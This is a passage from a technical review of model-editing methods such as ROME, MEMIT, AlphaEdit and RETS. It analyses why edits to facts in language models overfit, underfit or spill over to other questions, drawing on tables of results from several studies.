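| Multi-hop | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% | 42.51% |
| Other subject, after a sentence stating the new fact | 4.60% | 26.13% | 18.30% | 77.43% |
| Other subject, same relation | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% | 56.46% |

Fine-tuning also made the new answer likely for other companies, while ROME and MEMIT hardly did, as the share formula predicts. The key for "Amazon" should receive very little of an edit to Microsoft, but almost any question that names Microsoft should receive most of it. The first row therefore comes close to showing what the value itself encodes.

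The multi-hop result is harder to interpret because "Steve Jobs" is the right answer to half of the question. The correct final answer also became more likely after the ROME edit, rising from 5.20% to 17.96%, so the model was using the new fact correctly to some extent. For questions about other relations, the new answer isn't right for any part of the question. The correct answer's average probability on these questions fell from 6.95% to 1.80%, and it was more likely than the new answer on only 6.8% of them, compared with 80.4% before the edit.

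The value depends on the relation to some extent. In GPT-2 XL, the margins that Meng and colleagues reported for ROME imply that the new answer had an average probability of at least 98% on edit prompts and 63% on paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues found 35% for other questions about the same subject and 1% for the same question about other subjects. The prompts come from different test sets, and different text before the subject's name may explain some of the loss on paraphrases. But if the numbers are roughly comparable, ROME's values are too narrow, because they lose about a third of their effect when the wording changes, and also too broad, because they keep about a third of it when the question about the subject changes.

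### Newer models

In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran EVOKE on newer models. They counted how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one, whereas the table above reports average probabilities.

| Model after MEMIT | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
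| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.3% | 18.6% |

Counted this way, the original GPT-J results for MEMIT come to about 82% on same-subject questions, so the problem has barely shrunk. Unedited Llama-3.1 preferred the new answer on only 2.2% of those questions. It already preferred it on 10.4% of questions about other subjects, though, so the edit accounts for less than half of the 18.3%.

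The same edited models did much better in an ordinary chat. Ye and colleagues asked them the multi-hop questions as a user would and had another language model score each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with the new fact. Llama-3.1 scored 55.0 and Mistral 64.6 after editing with ROME, compared with 3.4 and 5.0 before editing. Most replies received either the top mark or the lowest. In Qwen3.5, 56.7% received the top mark and 24.2% the lowest.

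The values may still have been too broad. About 81% of the correct replies from the edited Qwen3.5 worked through the question step by step. A model that first writes down who founded Microsoft turns the hard question into one very close to the edit prompt, where even an overfitted value works. The chat results cover only multi-hop questions, so they don't include questions such as what year Microsoft was founded, which have no such intermediate step.

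### Does the edit bypass the relation?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Path Alignment*, call this problem a subject-dominant shortcut. In their example, an edit that makes Lionel Messi a German citizen also damages what the model knows about his family. They define the shortcut as a state in which the new answer $o_*$ hardly depends on the relation $r$ once the subject $s$ is given:

$$P(o_* \mid s, r) \approx P(o_* \mid s)$$

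To find out how this overfitting arises, researchers measured how strongly the value loss reacts to small changes in the model's internal vectors early in the search. Averaged over 100 edits in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, these gradients peaked at the last token of the subject and the last token of the relation. The early gradients are therefore not concentrated on the subject alone, but the second peak doesn't show that the model is using the relation. In a prompt such as "Lionel Messi is a citizen of", the model predicts its answer at the last relation token. Anything the subject contributes has to pass through that token, so a large gradient there is unavoidable.

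The claim that the search ends up ignoring the relation rests on causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Meng and colleagues used to choose where to edit. Liu and colleagues restored MLP outputs one at a time and compared how much this helped the new answer in the edited model with how much it helped the old answer in the original model. After editing, the contribution rose sharply at the last subject token but much less at the relation token.

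This result is weaker than it looks, because ROME writes its new value into an MLP at the last subject token. Restoring that MLP's output in the edited model puts back the very vector that the search optimised to produce the new answer. The measured contribution would rise sharply even if the value worked only for questions about citizenship. (If the noise falls only on the subject's tokens, as in the original method, the words of the relation are intact throughout, so the test can't show whether the answer still depends on them.)

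EVOKE tests the definition more directly by changing the relation and checking the answer. By this test, the shortcut exists but is only partial. The new answer is far too likely on other questions about the subject, but still much less likely than on the edit prompt, so $P(o_* \mid s, r)$ still varies considerably with $r$.

Liu and colleagues also changed the search itself. They first look for a vector at the last relation token that produces the new answer, then for a value at the subject that makes the model reproduce this vector. The value now has to match thousands of numbers, whereas in ROME's search it mainly has to make one probability high. They report that the change consistently improves answers to other questions about the subject. This supports the view that the loss causes the problem. However, their search also uses only the edit's own relation, so it still doesn't directly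 penalise spillover to other questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea earlier with a method called LTI, which constrains the edited model to process the new fact more like an unedited model that reads it in the prompt. For ROME in GPT-J, LTI cut the new answer's average probability on other questions about the subject, where it is wrong, from 54% to 10%. It hardly changed the probability of correct multi-hop answers. But the new answer was still more probable than the correct one on about 72% of the same-subject questions.

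### Step size

Some of the overfitting comes from how the search runs rather than from its loss function. ROME and MEMIT use a high learning rate of 0.5, then shrink the result if it has moved too far. Most later methods use the same settings because they make editing fast. Ye and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the resulting vectors were far outside the model's normal range, even after shrinking. A learning rate of 0.01 kept them within that range.

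This is unsurprising given the size of the steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for this search, first moves every coordinate by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. With 4,096 coordinates and a learning rate of 0.5, that first step is about 32 units long. Most of the movement is in coordinates that hardly affect the new answer on the edit prompt but may matter for other questions.

MEMIT with the lower learning rate beat MEMIT with LTI on every measure that Ye and colleagues compared, including edit success and the rate of overfitting. Many different values satisfy the loss equally well, and the step size affects which one the search finds. So we can't attribute all of the spillover in the EVOKE results to the wording of the edit prompt or to the missing relations.

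### Would a sparser value generalise better?

If much of the movement is unnecessary, removing it might help. Chen and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the change's coordinates to MEMIT's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STO}}(m) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MEMIT}}(m) + \lambda_1\,\|m - Wk\|_1$$

Here $m$ is the target and $Wk$ is the original output. Unlike a penalty on ordinary length, this one pushes small coordinates towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. The method is called sparse target optimisation (STO).

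Their aim was to stop edits in a large batch from interfering with each other, not to cure overfitting. For two facts $a$ and $b$ with value changes $r_a$ and $r_b$, the overlap between the two weight updates is

$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b\rangle = (r_a^T r_b)(v_a^T v_b), \qquad v_a = (k_ak_a^T + C_0)^{-1}k_a$$

with $v_b$ defined in the same way. Sparse changes tend to share fewer coordinates, which makes $r_a^Tr_b$ smaller. In Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty cut the average size of this product from 541 to 251 and barely raised the loss on the new answers.

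Edits can still interfere when their value changes are perpendicular. Edit $b$ adds $r_b\,(v_b^Tk_a)$ to the output for fact $a$, and this term doesn't depend on $r_a$. If the two keys overlap, the output for fact $a$ still includes some of $r_b$. This unwanted addition is perpendicular to $r_a$, which may well do less harm than an addition along or against it.

Chen and colleagues edited 2,000 facts at once and counted an edit as successful only if the model generated the exact new answer. Each gap in the table is the difference between two figures.

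| Model and benchmark | Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | MEMIT | 92.3% | 70.4% | 21.9 |
| | STO | 99.9% | 71.7% | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | MEMIT | 79.5% | 73.5% | 6.0 |
| | STO | 88.9% | 82.6% | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | MEMIT | 75.0% | 43.3% | 31.7 |
| | STO | 87.6% | 46.3% | 41.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | MEMIT | 61.2% | 52.2% | 9.0 |
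| | STO | 84.6% | 69.4% | 15.2 |

Success on paraphrases improved in all four comparisons, but success on edit prompts improved more, so the gap between them grew. We would expect this if sparsity helps edits work when many are made together but doesn't make individual values less dependent on their prompts. On CounterFact in Qwen, STO removed nearly all the failures on edit prompts, but more than a quarter of the paraphrases still failed.

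The earlier two-direction calculation suggests why. If the coordinates lined up with $u$ and $w$, the new penalty would put the whole change into whichever direction raised the new answer's lead more per unit. That would remove the spillover if the direction was $u$ but make it worse if it was $w$, so sparsity by itself doesn't favour a value specific to the relation.

### Free-text edits: overfitting or underfitting?

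Some edits teach a model a whole passage containing several facts, usually by training it to predict each word from the words before it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* that models trained this way recall the later facts in a passage much worse than the early ones. One measure of word overlap with the right answer dropped by up to 56%.

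They suspected that the model ties each fact to the text that precedes it. Suppose the passage gives Messi's date of birth and then says that he won the 2022 World Cup. A question about the World Cup normally doesn't include his date of birth, so the model may fail to recall the answer. To test this, they put the earlier part of the passage before the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer recovered almost completely.

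They also prove that a single training step can have this effect in a very simple model. The model attends almost entirely to two tokens, one relevant to the fact and one that only belongs to the context, and the training step links both to the new answer. If the two tokens receive equal attention and the step size is 0.7, the new answer scores 0.70 with the context token present, and the relevant token's old association scores 0.50. Without the context token, the new answer drops to 0.49 and the old association rises to 0.71.

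However, the theorem covers only step sizes below 1. By the same formulas, a step of 1.2 would give the new answer a score of 0.85 without the context, which is above 0.71. Stronger training removes the dependence on context in this model, so the proof fits a fact learned too weakly at least as well as one learned too rigidly.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for that reading in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. They found that, before any editing, Qwen2.5-7B's loss on such passages was lower for later sentences, even though the passages introduce new facts throughout. The pattern held when they shuffled the sentences, so the later facts weren't simply easier. On this account, the earlier text makes a new fact look like a natural continuation. The loss is then small from the start, and training stops changing the model before it knows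 the fact well enough to recall it without that text.

That measurement is only indirect support because it averages over all the words in a sentence. Repeated names and a familiar style also make later sentences easier to predict, so the average can fall even if the words that state the new fact are no easier to predict.

Their remedy, FOVEATED, randomly shifts the position information of the earlier text during editing, which makes that text less useful for prediction. Recall of individual facts improved in all 30 combinations of editor, model and benchmark, by 4.4 points on average. It improved even for a method that already included Zhou and colleagues' remedy, which trains the model to make the same predictions with and without the distant context. But FOVEATED both raises the initial loss and varies the context, so either account would predict the improvement.

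Restoring the context can't settle the matter either, because a weakly learned fact also benefits from a helpful hint. Two other experiments could separate the accounts:

- Keep training on the later facts and test them without the passage. If the model had underfitted, recall should catch up. If it had bound the facts to the passage, recall with the context should stay high while recall without it stalls or gets worse.
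- Put unrelated text of the same length before a fact, chosen so that it doesn't make the fact easier to predict. The underfitting account then expects little dependence on that text, while the binding account expects the model to need it anyway.

### How far does this apply to single-fact edits?

Neither account directly applies to ROME and MEMIT. The context-restoring test used fine-tuning and two methods that train small additional matrices. Wu and colleagues included two locate-then-edit methods, UnKE and µKE, but these optimise internal vectors to reproduce a whole passage. ROME's loss scores only the new answer and averages over different prefixes, which should discourage dependence on any one earlier text. ROME's edits also mostly survived long unrelated text in the tests by Yan and colleagues. Dependence on the text before the prompt is therefore at most a small part of the problem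 for single facts.

The words after the subject's name are a more likely source of trouble. "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" has few plausible answers, so a small change in the value may raise the probability of "Antarctica" to 95%, where ROME's search stops. "Slovenia lies in" has many more, including "Central Europe", so the same change may be too weak. This would be underfitting, much as with the later facts in a passage. Alternatively, the value may depend on some peculiarity of the words "belongs to the continent of", which would be overfitting, and a larger change would not fix it.

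Running the search past its usual stopping point would help show whether the value is too weak or too dependent on the prompt's wording. If it is too weak, results on paraphrases should improve. If it depends on the wording, they should improve little, while "Antarctica" becomes more common in answers to other questions about Slovenia. The learning-rate result gives some reason to doubt that these edits only need a stronger value, since MEMIT did well with much smaller steps and more ordinary vectors. But Ye and colleagues changed the step size, not the stopping point, so their result doesn't rule out underfitting on particular paraphrases.

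Another comparison suggests that training on only the new answer makes an edit carry over less well to questions that depend on it. Zhou and colleagues edited facts in Llama-3-8B and asked multi-hop questions that relied on them. Fine-tuning on complete statements made the new final answer more likely than the original one on 71.7% of questions, compared with 42.0% for ROME and 29.2% for the unedited model. The researchers attribute the gain to training on whole statements. That may be right, but fine-tuning also changes the weights differently from ROME, and this measure doesn't count the wrong answers that fine-tuning often produced in EVOKE's tests.

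## Do the edited weights reproduce the hidden state that was optimised?

The edited model may never reproduce the value that produced "Antarctica" during MEMIT's search. The search inserts the value directly, but after the edit, the new weights of several layers have to produce it. If their result isn't close enough, the edit can fail even on the edit prompt, where the key is the one the editor planned for.

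*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible causes of an unsuccessful edit, which it calls an UnderEdit: the ideal hidden state found by the search may not produce the new answer, or the edited weights may not produce that state. ROME's hard constraint largely rules out the second cause, but MEMIT and the methods derived from it have no such constraint.

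Even if the edited weights reproduced the optimised hidden state perfectly at the last edited layer, the model's computation would still differ from the one during the search. The search changes one vector, but the new weights act on every token. Attention in the lower edited layers can also already pass the altered representation of the subject to the words after "Slovenia".

### What least squares leaves undone

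For one fact in one layer, MEMIT delivers only $q/(1+q)$ of the planned change, where $q$ is again the edit key's whitened similarity to itself. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, measured how much $q$ varies across 500 edits. Its 95th percentile was 48.9 times its 5th percentile on zsRE and four to five times on CounterFact. We can't calculate the shortfall from this ratio alone, because it also depends on the size of $q$. If $q$ runs from 1 to 5, MEMIT delivers between 50% and 83% of the planned change, but if $q$ runs from 20 to 100, it delivers at least 95% for every edit.

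With many facts, the keys also compete. Let $G = K_1^TC_0^{-1}K_1$ hold the whitened similarities between the edit keys. What the update delivers at those keys is

$$\Delta K_1 = R\,G\,(I+G)^{-1}$$

Suppose two keys each have a similarity of 4 to themselves and 3 to each other. Each fact would receive 80% of its intended change if edited alone, but when the two are edited together, each receives about 69% of its own change and 19% of the other's. The least-squares solution leaves this error because removing it would take a larger update, which would disturb the old memories more.

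### Dividing the change among layers

MEMIT divides the remaining gap between the current and optimised hidden states equally among the layers still to be edited. It recomputes the gap and the keys after each edit because an edit in layer 4 changes the key in layer 5. Later layers can then make up for earlier shortfalls, but any shortfall at the last layer remains.

This recomputation uses only the prompts used to compute the edit. Layer 5's update is computed for a key that already reflects the edit in layer 4. If the layer 4 edit has little effect on "Republic of Slovenia", its key in layer 5 will lack part of that effect, so the shortfall could grow from layer to layer.

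*DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the hidden state remained from its target after editing with AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT that restricts each update so that it has no effect on a set of protected keys. In Llama-3-8B, after edits to layers 4 to 8, the distance was still about 33% of its initial value. Each layer's update produced only about half of its share of the change at the edit key, because the same least-squares problem also protects old knowledge. The change that was produced then shifted direction as it passed through later layers. For comparison, the paper plots a curve on which the cosine with the intended direction is multiplied by 0.73 at each layer.

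A short calculation connects these numbers. If each layer delivers a fraction $c$ of its portion and nothing is lost on the way, the part of the gap left after $n$ layers is

$$\prod_{m=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{c}{m}\Big)$$

With $c$ at one half, the remaining gap is 50% for one layer, 38% for two and 25% for five. If 0.73 is also the fraction of a change that survives each further layer, the gap after five layers is 34%. The close match with the measured third is partly luck, because 0.73 is a cosine, which measures direction and not size. But the calculation shows why using more layers shrinks the gap without closing it, as Chen and colleagues found.

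*PMET* (2023) divides the gap by the square root of the number of remaining layers, so the first of five layers takes on 45% of it instead of 20%. In the same calculation, without losses on the way, 13% of the gap remains instead of 25%. This is consistent with PMET's ablation, in which spreading the gap evenly did much worse on edit prompts and paraphrases but preserved unrelated knowledge better.

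Choosing better targets for the layers doesn't remove the shortfall. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) optimises a target at the lowest edited layer, then runs the model forward to get compatible targets for the layers above. When Chen and colleagues tried such targets, each layer still produced about half of the intended change.

### Is even spreading itself the fault?

In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that MEMIT makes edits less accurate by dividing one optimised change among several layers. For 200 CounterFact facts, they took the change that MEMIT assigns to each layer and inserted it into the unedited model, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the last layer's portion raised the new answer's probability by nearly 1. Each earlier layer's portion raised it by less than 0.7,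 and the first layer's by less than 0.1. Vectors optimised separately for each layer worked almost perfectly at every layer.

This comparison is unfair to MEMIT because the first layer in Llama-3 gets a fifth of the change, which was never meant to produce the answer by itself. A more worrying result is that the outputs MEMIT assigns to the lower layers grew less and less similar to the ones optimised there directly. A direction that works at layer 8 may be the wrong one to write at layer 4.

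Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error in the weights, but it is poor evidence that distance from the last layer $L$ causes the error. The bound seems to grow steadily with that distance because it contains the term $(L-l)\|R^L\|$, where $R^L$ is the gap at layer $L$. But their own definitions allow the factor $(L-l)$ to be replaced by $(L-l)/(L-l+1)$, which never exceeds 1. However, they also report experiments in which the error grew with the batch size and the number of earlier edits.

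Their clearest evidence that the edited weights do not reproduce the optimised hidden state comes from a test that does not spread the update across layers. They updated the layers in order and optimised a new target for each, stopping each search once its loss fell below 0.05. If the first layer's edited weights had reproduced their target, the second search should have ended almost at once. In Llama-3, the first search took 25 steps on average, the second 11.1 and the third 0.6. In GPT-J, the averages were 10.5, 1.7 and 0.1.

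Their method, BLUE, therefore edits only the first and last of the usual layers, each with its own target. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, it raised MEMIT's paraphrase score on CounterFact from 64.7% to 94.1% in Llama-3. But ordinary MEMIT had badly damaged that model, so much of the gain probably comes from avoiding the damage. In GPT-J, where the damage was milder, the score rose from 95.5% to 96.9%.

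### Measuring UnderEdit and repeating the edit

Baghel and colleagues measured the gap by its effect on the answer. They averaged the reciprocal of the new answer's probability over 1,000 simultaneous edits, once with the ideal state substituted and once with the edited weights. The average is 1 if every new answer has a probability of 1. They then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the ideal state, on the edited model until the two averages differed by at most 1. The table shows results on CounterFact, where an answer counts as a success only if it is the model's top prediction.

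| Model and method | Round | Average, ideal state | Average, edited weights | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 1 | 1.04 | 11,361 | 79.0% | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| | 4 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 99.7% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 | 1.03 | 2.25 | 99.0% | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| | 2 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 99.3% | 80.7% | 66.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 1 | 1.01 | 200 | 91.7% | 70.3% | 29.3% |
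| | 2 | 16.8 | 4,681 | 14.3% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, PMET | 1 | 1.09 | 4.41 | 94.3% | 68.3% | 76.3% |
| | 2 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 95.3% | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 1 | 12,599 | 116,385 | 21.7% | 3.0% | 91.7% |
| | 10 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 99.3% | 24.7% | 75.3% |

The two causes are easy to separate in the first row. An average of 1.04 means that the new answer had a mean probability of at least 96% under the ideal state, yet the edited weights failed on 21% of edit prompts. The figure of 11,361 exaggerates the typical gap, because a single edit with a probability of one in 11 million could produce it. For PMET in GPT-2 XL, the ideal state itself failed on some facts, so the edited weights don't account for all the failures.

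The same pattern appeared on zsRE. In the first round in GPT-2 XL, MEMIT averaged 1.02 under the ideal state and 2,035 with the edited weights, and it succeeded on 69.0% of edit prompts. After three rounds, it succeeded on all of them. ROME collapsed in every model in the first round, but it had to make its 1,000 edits one after another, so those results don't test whether a single update reaches its target.

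Why does repetition work? For one fact in one layer with a fixed target, each round delivers the same fraction of the remaining gap, and the updates add up to

$$\frac{r\,k^TC_0^{-1}}{1+q}\Big(1+\frac{1}{1+q}+\frac{1}{(1+q)^2}+\cdots\Big)=\frac{r\,k^TC_0^{-1}}{q}$$

The right-hand side is ROME's update. Repeating the edit therefore gradually undoes the compromise MEMIT makes to preserve old knowledge, which is consistent with the drop in neighbouring facts. Llama-2 had already lost most of those facts after one round of MEMIT, and the second round ruined the model.

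### The effect on other prompts

In a single layer, a shortfall at the edit key reduces the edit in the same proportion at every other key, so the edit can fail on other prompts even when it works on the edit prompt. In the earlier Slovenia example, "Europe" leads by 3 and the full edit moves the gap by 6. If a third of the change is missing, the gap on the edit prompt moves by only 4, and "Antarctica" still wins with a probability of 73%. Now suppose "Republic of Slovenia" has a share of 0.6. The full edit would move its gap by 3.6, which is enough to change the answer, but the weakened edit moves it by only 2.4, so the model still answers "Europe".

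How many failures this gap causes depends heavily on the benchmark. After repetition had fixed nearly every edit prompt in GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's paraphrase success had risen from 58.7% to 88.0% on zsRE, but only from 22.0% to 35.7% on CounterFact. Most CounterFact paraphrases therefore still failed after the edited weights reproduced the target hidden state. ROME's single edits also often fail on paraphrases, even though they have no such gap.

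Chen and colleagues multiplied AlphaEdit's updates by a range of factors. Larger updates helped edit prompts and paraphrases but harmed neighbouring facts. The best overall score came at a factor of 0.9, even though the updates were already missing a third of the planned change before they were shrunk.

DOW-KE optimises the weights directly, so it has no intermediate hidden state to reproduce. It keeps the part of the update that determines which keys trigger it, and optimises what gets written in all the layers together, with the new weights in place. In its developers' comparison with AlphaEdit, the two methods scored nearly the same on neighbouring facts, about 78%. On paraphrases, the new answer was more probable than the old one 95.6% of the time with DOW-KE and 90.1% with AlphaEdit. This is good evidence that the gap between the optimised hidden state and the one the edited weights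 produce matters. However, direct optimisation may also find better values to write, and the lenient scoring doesn't separate edits that only just succeed from those that succeed clearly.

### Masked diffusion models

In the cases so far, the optimised hidden state works, but the edited weights fail to reproduce it. A related mismatch occurs in masked diffusion models such as LLaDA, which fill in a masked answer over several passes, because the hidden state is optimised for an input that soon changes. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT by placing one mask for each token of the new answer and optimising the value to predict all of them at once. To make Messi play for "Inter Miami", for example, the value has to produce both words while both are masked. During generation, the model may fill in "Inter" first and then have to predict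 "Miami" from an input that the optimisation never used.

An ordinary language model doesn't have this problem, because it predicts each token of the answer from the ones before it during both the search and generation. Park and Jo compared two diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size, using 200 facts for each answer length.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
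|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

CounterFact could hardly have revealed this decline, since about 98% of its answers are a single token for LLaDA.

One test of the cause used edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from the fully masked answer. For four-token answers, revealing the first correct token then made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 53.4% of cases. Since the revealed token was always correct, earlier mistakes by the model can't explain these failures.

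Their correction reveals random subsets of the answer during the search, so that the value has to work in many partly filled states. It does not change the formula for the weights or the choice of layers. For four-token answers, success on edit prompts rose from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. Success on paraphrases rose from 14% to 36% in LLaDA and from 20% to 60% in Dream.

With the same correction, AlphaEdit reached 91% on the four-token edit prompts in LLaDA, compared with 73% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit uses MEMIT's search for the target hidden state and differs only in how it turns that target into weights, so at least some of MEMIT's remaining failures probably come from edited weights that don't reproduce the target.

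## Why does the edit depend on the last subject token?

Ordinary (autoregressive) language models have a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. Only the subject and the words before it can therefore affect the key that ROME and MEMIT read at the last subject token. Masked diffusion models instead let every token attend to the whole prompt.

### Which words can affect the key

With the mask in place, the key at token $i$ in layer $l$ is a function of the text so far:

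$$k_i^{l} = f^{l}(x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

Suppose an editor wants to change Slovenia's capital in Llama-2 and reads the key at "ia", the last token of the name.

| Prompt | Words that can affect the key at "ia" | Words that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Slovenia is | The capital of Slovenia | is |
| Slovenia has as its capital | Slovenia | has as its capital |
| Slovenia has as its currency | Slovenia | has as its currency |

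The last two prompts have exactly the same key, although one is about the capital and the other is about the currency. This is why several edits to one subject can interfere with each other.

In the first prompt, "capital" comes before the name and can affect the key, but such words seem to change it only moderately, so the key still mostly reflects who the subject is. Dong and colleagues found that one person's keys for different relations were only about 40% as far apart as the keys of different people. If all these keys are equally long and different people's keys are perpendicular, the cosine between one person's keys is about 0.84.

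Changing the word order can also weaken an edit, even when the name and the question stay the same. An edit key computed from "The capital of Slovenia is" includes any influence from the words "The capital of", which come before the name. In "Slovenia has as its capital", no words come before the name, so the key lacks that influence and may receive less than the full edit.

The causal mask is a good reason not to read the key before the last subject token. At the first token of "New York", the mask prevents the key from depending on "York". If the preceding words are the same, "New Zealand" has an identical key at that token, so an edit using that key would also apply to New Zealand at full strength.

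Guo and colleagues go further and describe the last subject token as a forced choice in autoregressive models. But the causal mask rules out only earlier tokens, which can't attend to the whole subject. In "Slovenia has as its capital", the word "has" can also attend to the whole name, and "capital" can attend to the whole prompt. Experiments are needed to rule out those later positions.

The last subject token does have a practical advantage in autoregressive models. As Park and Jo point out, its vector is the same whether or not an answer follows the prompt, so an editor can compute it from either text. In a diffusion model, the masks that stand for the answer can change the subject's vector. Park and Jo therefore had to add the same masks to every input the editor used, to keep the search for the value consistent with the key.

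*SUIT* (2025) compared the residual stream before and after editing with several methods and found that it generally changed most at the last token of the subject's name, such as "ner" in "Donner". We would expect this because the update is computed for that token's key. A prompt that rewords or omits the name may therefore have no token where the edit takes full effect.

### Moving the edit to the end of the question

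*Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests how much the position matters. It runs ROME and MEMIT on KEBench, a benchmark of questions and paraphrases, and writes the edit at either the last subject token or the last token of the question.

| Method | Position of the edit | Original question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Last subject token | 77.90% | 68.40% |
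| ROME | End of the question | 44.10% | 23.60% |
| MEMIT | Last subject token | 74.80% | 64.30% |
| MEMIT | End of the question | 37.60% | 27.10% |

ROME's accuracy on paraphrases was 88% of its accuracy on the original questions when the edit was at the subject, but 54% when the edit was at the end of the question. For MEMIT, the figures were 86% and 72%. These larger relative drops for edits at the end fit the account of the key. Every word in the question can affect the key at the end, so a paraphrase can change that key even if the name stays the same.

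The large drop in accuracy on the original questions is harder to explain. ROME's constraint guarantees the target value at the edit key, whichever token the editor takes that key from, so an edit should normally work on its own prompt. The drop may occur because the subject's vector remains unedited. Attention in later layers can still carry the old answer from that vector to the end of the question, where the new value has to outweigh it within the search's limits. It may also occur because an edit at the end of the question directly affects only the prediction of the answer's first token. The model predicts the rest from later positions, which the edit reaches only through attention. The KEBench scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

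The scores also do not show that the end of a prompt is always a bad place to edit. UnKE, Deng and colleagues' method, edits at the last token of the question, so it does not need to find a subject, which is often difficult in a long passage with many names. But it optimises the hidden state at that token, then trains a whole layer, including its attention, to reproduce that state while keeping the states of earlier tokens unchanged, rather than relying on one key in one MLP matrix. *AnyEdit* (2025) also moves away from the subject by splitting a long answer into chunks and editing the last token of each one.

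### Relation information at the end of the prompt

If an edit affects too many questions about the subject because its key can't include the relation, the obvious remedy is to edit at a token whose key can include it. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) looked for such a token with a variant of causal tracing that adds noise to the words of the relation instead of the subject.

In GPT-2 XL, restoring outputs at the last relation token (also the last token of the prompt) recovered an average of 2.23 percentage points of the old answer's probability across layers. No other position recovered more than 0.06. In GPT-J, the last relation token recovered 3.15 points and no other position recovered more than 0.06. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern, but the effects were tiny, at 0.06 points for the last relation token and at most 0.02 elsewhere.

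These numbers make the last relation token look more special than it is. The model predicts the answer there, so information about the relation has to reach that token whatever route it takes. The effect at the last subject token is near zero partly because the causal mask keeps the subject's vector clean when the noise falls only on words after the name, so restoring it changes nothing. Only prompts with relation words before the name can show whether the subject's vector carries information about the relation.

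Liu and colleagues also decoded the vector at the last relation token at each layer and compared the top 50 tokens with a list of 200 plausible answers for each relation. In GPT-2 XL, the overlap grew until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top tokens at layer 15 included "English", but also "color" and "flu". By layer 35, they included "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi". Blocking the MLPs at this token reduced the overlap much more than blocking attention did.

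This is good evidence that the model narrows the possible answers to the right type at this position, mostly by the middle-to-late layers. ROME normally edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18 and at an earlier token, before most of that narrowing has happened.

### What an editor gains and loses by moving

To use this, Liu and colleagues built RETS, which applies a ROME-style update at the last relation token in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL, layer 18 of GPT-J and layer 23 of Llama-2. RETS also adds a "subject constraint", which protects the outputs for CounterFact prompts about other subjects. In the update formula, this replaces $C$ with

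$$C + K_pK_p^T$$

where the columns of $K_p$ are the keys at the last relation token of those prompts.

The table compares ROME with RETS and with a version that lacks the subject constraint. All three succeeded on at least 98% of edit prompts. On paraphrases, the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. The last two columns show how often the correct answer remained more probable than the new one on questions the edit should not affect.

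| Model | Method | Paraphrases | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| | RETS without constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
| | RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| | RETS without constraint | 82.0% | 23.7% | 90.7% |
| | RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
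| | RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

Moving the edit protected other facts about the subject. After a ROME edit changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL also output Shanghai Shenhua as his club. After the same edit with RETS, it still output FC Barcelona. But RETS was worse on paraphrases in every model, and without the subject constraint, it badly damaged facts about other subjects.

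The near-perfect success on edit prompts also helps interpret the KEBench result, because it shows that an edit at the end of a prompt can work, at least when the editor uses a later layer and the scoring is lenient. Both studies still found that edits in this position carry over less well to paraphrases.

The keys may explain why. At the last relation token, Liu and colleagues found a mean cosine of only 0.39 between keys from paraphrases, compared with 0.54 between keys from prompts about different subjects. So two questions about different countries could have closer keys than two wordings of the same question about one country.

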